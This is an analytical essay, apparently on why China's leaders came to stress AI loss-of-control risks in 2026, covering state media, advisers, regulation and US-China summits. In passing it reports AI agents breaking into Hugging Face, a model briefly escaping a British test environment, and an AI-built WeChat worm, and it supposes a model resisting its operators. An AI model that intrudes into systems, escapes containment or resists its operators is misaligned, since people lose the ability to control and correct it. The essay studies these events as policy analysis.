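OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI says it only worked out on July 20 that they were probably responsible. Xi had spoken in Shanghai on July 17, so the incident can't explain what he said there about human control. The regulator's loss-of-control scenario of 2024 and Xi's mention of "unprecedented" risks in 2025 came even earlier.

On 6 August a *People's Daily* commentary by Meng Fanzhe said the break-in had shown that governance couldn't keep up with the technology. On 1 October *Science and Technology Daily* asked in a headline whether AI development needed to slow down after so many loss-of-control incidents, a question state media had mostly avoided. The *Qiushi* article about threats to human survival followed in November. The incidents best explain this sequence, because none of the slower causes changed much between July and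 November.

Beijing was also alarmed by a threat to WeChat, the app on which much of Chinese daily life depends. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts. The hacking ability of the best models was leading Beijing to see the dangers differently, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. In the same report, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says that jumps in capability, incidents that acted as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority.

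Warnings from American laboratories got a more mixed reception in China. They drew attention, according to a Reuters report on NDTV, but they were easy to reject because they came with arguments for keeping China behind. By September, Chinese officials had also been publishing about loss of control over AI for two years.

Advisers can still interpret the same incident differently, and which interpretation reaches the leaders may depend on whom they ask. Meng's commentary focuses on the aftermath of the break-in, when safeguards stopped several closed models from helping to analyse the attack. Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Meng concludes that open models can make AI safer because more people can inspect them. The London statement that Yao and Zhang signed in April calls for special care with open models, and the break-in can support that view too.

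### Choosing experts who already agree

Perhaps the influence runs the other way, and leaders promote scientists who say what the leaders already think. Experts certainly follow the leader's words. On 4 November a *People's Daily* column for eminent writers opened with the questions Xi asked in July about living with machines that begin to think. Someone who read only that column might credit its author with a concern that came from Xi.

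If leaders chose scientists for their views on *risk*, however, the scientists should have stated those views before they were chosen, and official praise should mention those views. Gao lectured to the Politburo three years before his paper on the dangers of AGI. Xi wrote to Yao about four years after Yao began talking about safety, but in the published reply Xi praised his teaching and patriotism. The Party probably chose both men for their prestige, usefulness and loyalty.

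Real influence is somewhat more plausible if the Party picked a scientist for other reasons and he then turned out to be worried about AI, because he would be telling the leaders something they hadn't selected him to say. But selection still limits the advice they hear, because a scientist who thought China should stop building large models would probably never have become useful enough to be asked.

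### How each explanation does on the tests

The entries below are judgements about the public record, and an unpublished memo could change several of them.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Authorship | What it explains best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warnings | Before most of the official texts | Good on loss of control, modest on "human control" | Proven only for the 2021 norms | AI that escapes, copies itself or seeks power |
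| The Party's habit of control | Before everything | Good on "controllable", poor on details | Party bodies approve all the main texts | The basic slogans |
| A seat in rule-making | Very good for 2023 | Good for texts aimed at foreigners | Diplomats probably helped, but no names are public | Xi's 2023 initiative and part of his 2026 speech |
| Security services | Early enough to matter, though Chen's 2026 article is not | Good on hacking, leaks and political content | Security bodies appear in lower-ranking texts | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
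| Incidents of 2026 | Too late for Xi's July speech | Articles cite them directly | Does not apply | The stronger language from August to November |
| Choosing scientists who agree | Poor for Gao, unclear for Yao | Experts quote Xi | Does not apply | Why no known adviser asks China to stop |

Several of these causes probably worked together. A scientist can supply an idea that a diplomat finds useful and a security official already half believes, and an accident abroad can then make it urgent. The clearest evidence of scientists' influence would be a text that was inconvenient for everyone else, such as an order to delay a Chinese model because it resisted its operators, but nobody has reported one.

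### Has the concern changed what China does?

The regulator issued guidelines in May 2026, and the state has also ordered a compulsory national standard on the basic safety of AI agents, according to Meng's commentary.

Deployment has grown much faster. By Chen's figures, Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users in June 2026 and processed over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In a January 2026 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology supports the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 and argues that growth will last only if a "safety core" goes into the "development flywheel".

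Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, as quoted by Huanqiu, puts the two aims in one sentence. It commits the state to supporting AI theory, algorithms, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, and promoting AI's use. The sentence includes no rule for what should happen if monitoring shows that a model is too dangerous to use.

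Wu Jiangxing of the engineering academy has made the clearest argument for treating safety and growth as one project. At a conference in Chengdu in January 2026, he compared the AI contest to a marathon with a blurred finishing line. He said the winner would be the country that spread AI through its economy most efficiently, whoever made the breakthroughs. According to *Global Times*' Chinese edition, he argued that wide use depends on safety, because the public won't dare to use AI without knowing how safe it is, and power companies and banks won't adopt it until they know what a mistake would cost and who would pay.

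A leader who accepted this argument would fund testing, write standards and punish careless companies, which is roughly what China does. The argument gives him no reason to delay a model that scientists fear if customers trust it.

Tse's description of the leadership fits this conduct. He says Beijing treats AI as "a general-purpose technology, not a 'god-in-a-box'", like electricity or the car, with great benefits and dangers that regulation can manage. Governments generally regulate cars to make them safer without considering whether to stop making them. A government that expected a machine to escape human control permanently would be more likely to restrict the most capable systems before anything went wrong.

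But leaders who fear losing control of AI, and fear losing to the United States more, would act the same way. The advisers' saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security would then express a painful trade-off. Beijing would build quickly and write rules as it went under either belief, so outsiders can't tell from its conduct so far which one the leaders hold. They could tell from a decision that meant giving up something valuable. If Chinese regulators held back a profitable model for fear of losing control of it, Tse's comparison would look much weaker.

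### Three summits and one alarm line

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. The public record of the first, in Beijing in May, contains little more than Trump's remark that he and Xi had talked about possible guardrails.

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Each side published its own version of the agreement, with the same commitments. The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November.

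The dialogue's American name is not evidence that China's leaders have accepted the scientists' fears about machines far cleverer than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial". Beijing said it "attaches importance" to his term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but kept writing "AI".

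US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences.

Xi and Trump then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI *anquan* risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites Xinhua. The wording about human control is close to a phrase that a ministry's advisory committee had published five years earlier. Trump told the regional summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

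Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the same account, also from Bessent. The agreement is narrower than what the scientists wanted because it concerns who gives orders in war. A model could escape from a civilian laboratory without either government violating the agreement.

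The press reports don't credit any Chinese scientist with a part in the three summits, though they say Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended the first two. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a meeting with AI, farm exports, Iran and tariffs on the agenda.

Scholars did some of the preparatory work unofficially. In February 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. The talks covered the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, among other subjects. The Tsinghua centre published a report the following month, with a chapter on whether China and the United States can contain that risk. The report's contributors are mostly experts on security and foreign affairs,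 not computer scientists, and no public evidence connects their work to the September agreement.

The exchange on testing gives scientists a clearer chance to contribute. Officials can't compare methods for detecting dangerous abilities without the people who run the tests, so the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CnAISDA might send experts. The exchange would be a small step towards the pre-release testing of frontier models that the London signatories had asked for.

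### Safety as a way to hold China back

Beijing has a reason to be wary of warnings about AI even when it believes them. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre told AFP that Beijing fears other countries may invoke "security" to limit China's technology, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Chen made the same complaint under the fourth risk, as did Xi in Shanghai when he objected to overstretching national security. According to Jiang, Chen had written in 2025, before the year's incidents, that foreign efforts to suppress China's cyber industry were the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity.

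American behaviour gives the suspicion some support. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is among the best-known people calling for caution, but he also backs export controls on advanced chips and has called for measures that would slow China enough to widen the American lead, according to Mint. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" make cooperation harder. *Global Times* called Amodei's plan to contain China an "unrealistic delusion". Trump has also said plainly that he wants to stay ahead, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the chip restrictions would remain.

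This makes it harder for Chinese scientists who fear loss of control to make their case. When Yao or Zeng tells officials that frontier AI could escape its makers, those officials also hear the same argument from Americans who want to deny China chips. The scientists can answer that the danger is real whoever points it out, and that a Chinese model could escape too, as Kimi K3 briefly did from a British test environment.
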